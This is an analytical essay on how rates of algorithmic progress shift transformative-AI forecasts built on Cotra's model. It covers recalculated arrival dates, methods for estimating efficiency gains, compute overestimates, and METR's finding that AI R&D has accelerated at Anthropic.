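A simple calculation isolates the effect of algorithms. Suppose transformative AI requires 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods, close to Cotra's median. The largest run of 2020 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as GPT-3, and physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Effective compute must then rise by a factor of 3.3 × 10^11, or 11.5 orders of magnitude. If algorithms improve a-fold a year, the number of years this takes is

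11.5 / (log₁₀ 3.6 + log₁₀ a)

The last two columns of the table give the size and cost of the run that finally meets the requirement. The cost is based on Cotra's forecast that the price of computing halves every two and a half years.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Requirement met | Physical compute of the run | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold (close to Cotra's rate) | 2037 | 6 × 10^32 FLOP | $60 trillion |
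| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted) | 2035 | 4 × 10^31 FLOP | $7 trillion |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI, as Alexander reports it) | 2031 | 5 × 10^29 FLOP | $200 billion |
| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2029 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | $17 billion |

Raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 1.35-fold to 3-fold a year brings the forecast date forward by almost six years. A forecaster would have to make the compute requirement more than 600,000 times larger to cancel that shift.

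The calculation assumes that both growth rates stay constant, that one multiplier holds at every scale, that AI does not speed up its own development, and that someone starts the run as soon as it is possible. It also keeps the requirement fixed when the rate changes, which is reasonable only if the requirement was derived from something other than recent models, as Cotra's was.

Constant growth in physical compute is the least realistic of these assumptions. It makes the forecasts with slow algorithmic progress too early, because nobody could spend $60 trillion, more than half of the world's yearly output, on one training run. With Cotra's budgets and prices, the simplified forecast for the same requirement is 2049 if algorithms halve the compute needed every three years, and 2033 if they cut it 3-fold every year. Changing this rate alone moves the date by 16 years because slower algorithmic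 progress requires more physical compute, which becomes increasingly hard to pay for.

### How researchers made the newer estimates

The 6-fold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who wanted to compare models that had taken different tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* they give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a steepness α, and fit all of these at once to

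score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With every model on one scale, Ho and colleagues could ask how much less training compute later models needed to reach the same capability.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the statistical method. Epoch AI lists three results from the same study. The main method gives 6-fold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold across families of models. A simpler regression gives 20-fold, and comparing models directly gives about 10-fold, with individual comparisons ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold.

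Estimates of algorithmic progress from direct comparisons can be badly wrong when there are few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If algorithms improved fivefold every month, they would improve more than 200-million-fold a year. A less extreme comparison pairs GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that was trained with the same amount of compute and does far better on a test of general knowledge. From this pair, Ho estimates progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

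The choice of older model can also inflate the result. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives one of the highest estimates of how quickly later developers match an earlier model with less compute. A commenter objected that some earlier models, such as Grok 3, had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any competent successor would look like a huge advance over them. The objection seems right if the aim is to measure the best methods of each year, but the higher number might still be useful to a government that wants to know how soon others can copy a dangerous model.

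*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used another method to estimate algorithmic progress. It compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share the same algorithms. Within a family, ten times more compute made the tasks a model could complete about 2.8 times longer. Across the whole field, task length had been doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. At the rate measured within families, that growth requires about 14 times more effective compute each year. If physical compute grew about fourfold, algorithms must have supplied the remaining factor of 3.5.

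Whitfill and colleagues also doubt that the two factors are independent. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so algorithmic progress slows when growth in compute does. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend. By that reasoning, forecasters should not vary the algorithmic rate while holding growth in compute fixed, as the calculation above does. But the model assumes that AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of compute.

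Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI article is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. In the simple calculation, effective compute would reach the required 10^35 FLOP in 2027 at the 10-fold rate, and would have reached it in early 2025 at the 50-fold rate. Since no transformative AI appeared that year, anyone who believes the 50-fold rate has held since 2020 must also believe the requirement is at least about 10^37 FLOP.

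### When better data counts as a better algorithm

Most of these methods treat anything that saves training compute as algorithmic progress, including better data, so Ho prefers the term "software progress". Data has become a large expense for developers. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spend billions on data.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, can make estimates of algorithmic progress misleading. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10^25 FLOP and then uses it to teach a small one, which reaches nearly the same level with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Researchers who count only the small model's training will record a gain of more than 30-fold. But the developer still had to train the large model, and could not have used distillation to surpass it with the original 10^25 FLOP. Distillation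 reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, while a forecast of transformative AI concerns a capability that no model has yet.

Hernandez and Brown's test could capture almost no gains from better training data, because every network learned from the same collection of images. Part of the difference between their 1.7-fold estimate and the recent ones may therefore exist because researchers now let the training data vary.

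Reinforcement learning has widened the meaning of "algorithm" further. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares models' pretraining loss, the error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reproduces the numbers for four OpenAI models:

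| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on the capability index but barely differ on the loss-based measure that Ho and colleagues used in 2024. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but ranks third in capability. The index also rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while loss stayed nearly constant.

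Other improvements are missing from the estimates altogether. As chips get faster, engineers have to work hard just to keep using the same share of their capacity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if they succeed, an outsider sees only a company training larger models and counts the engineers' work as growth in compute.

### Less compute than outsiders thought

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of them advanced the frontier. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

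In the simple calculation, the largest run of 2026 uses about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, at least six times as much as most of these models. If outsiders overestimated compute more for recent models than for older ones, they also underestimated how fast algorithms were improving. Correcting a sixfold error that built up over six years would raise a measured rate of 3-fold a year to about 4-fold. Other developers may have trained larger models, so this correction need not apply to the whole industry.

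Kaplan's account conflicts with Alexander's statement that AI has improved since 2020 because of compute and giant data centres. The conflict is partly about which compute they mean. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company can use an enormous data centre for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers without devoting most of it to one training run. The inequality in Cotra's forecast counts only the compute used in the final training run.

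### Whether progress sped up in 2026

An estimate of the average rate since 2020 can miss a recent change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. Its main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), is that the capability scores of Anthropic's models have risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's central estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

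METR measured capability, not algorithmic efficiency, but its results can be roughly converted. The conversion assumes that scores rise by the same amount for every order of magnitude of effective compute, and that effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year, or about one order of magnitude. At 1.9 times that pace, effective compute would grow by almost two orders of magnitude a year. If physical compute still grows 3.6-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 25-fold a year to account for the rest. That figure would include better data, reinforcement learning and anything else that raises test scores.

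There are several reasons not to use the 25-fold figure in a forecast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, again with a lot of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

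The result depends partly on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend. But METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so the evidence for a recent doubling comes mainly from one company.

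### Why the forecasts moved

Most of the change since 2020 comes from correcting a mistaken input, the rate of algorithmic progress. The 3-fold estimate for language models covers 2012 to 2023, and most of those years had passed when Cotra wrote. Algorithms had probably been improving at more than twice Cotra's rate all along, so the forecast would have been wrong even if they had not sped up after 2020. In the simple calculation, correcting the rate accounts for almost six of the eight years between 2037 and 2029.

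The further step from 3-fold to 6-fold or 10-fold is harder to interpret. Newer studies measure capability instead of loss, so they include gains from reinforcement learning that older studies could not detect. Some of the increase therefore comes from the change in definition, and some is probably real, since those methods barely existed for language models before 2024. Davidson (2026) adds in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that when a method's benefit grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on exactly how it is measured.

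The wider definition of algorithmic progress, which includes gains from better data, mostly suits a forecast date. A developer who saves compute through better data can build the same model just as early as one who saves it through a better network. But the wider definition is a poor guide to what the methods of 2020 could have done, because it includes gains from data that nobody had in 2020.

### Whether the framework was vindicated

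Alexander thinks the history is encouraging for forecasters. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computing. The strange collection of biological anchors mattered little because the extremes cancelled out. Keeping only the anchor for a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. The calculation with Cotra's own budgets supports this, since changing only that estimate moves the date from 2049 to 2033.

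However, current expectations are also forecasts. Crox's date of 2030 matches what many people in the field now believe, but some of them believe it because of the same trends that Crox put into the model, so the agreement is only weak evidence for that date. Crox also had to lower the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude to reach 2030, and a model with two inputs that flexible could have matched a wide range of dates.

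Cotra's probabilities are harder to defend than the structure of the model. Cotra gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as today's median, despite openly calling the algorithmic input a rough guess. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed at the time that the input rested on one paper about image classifiers, but mentioned it only in passing, in an argument mainly about Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closest to the real problem in 2022. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and he criticised the model for using single values for the rates of progress in algorithms and prices instead of distributions that could change over time. A distribution that gave serious weight to 3-fold a year would have made the early 2030s much more probable, even if Cotra had kept 1.35-fold as the central guess.
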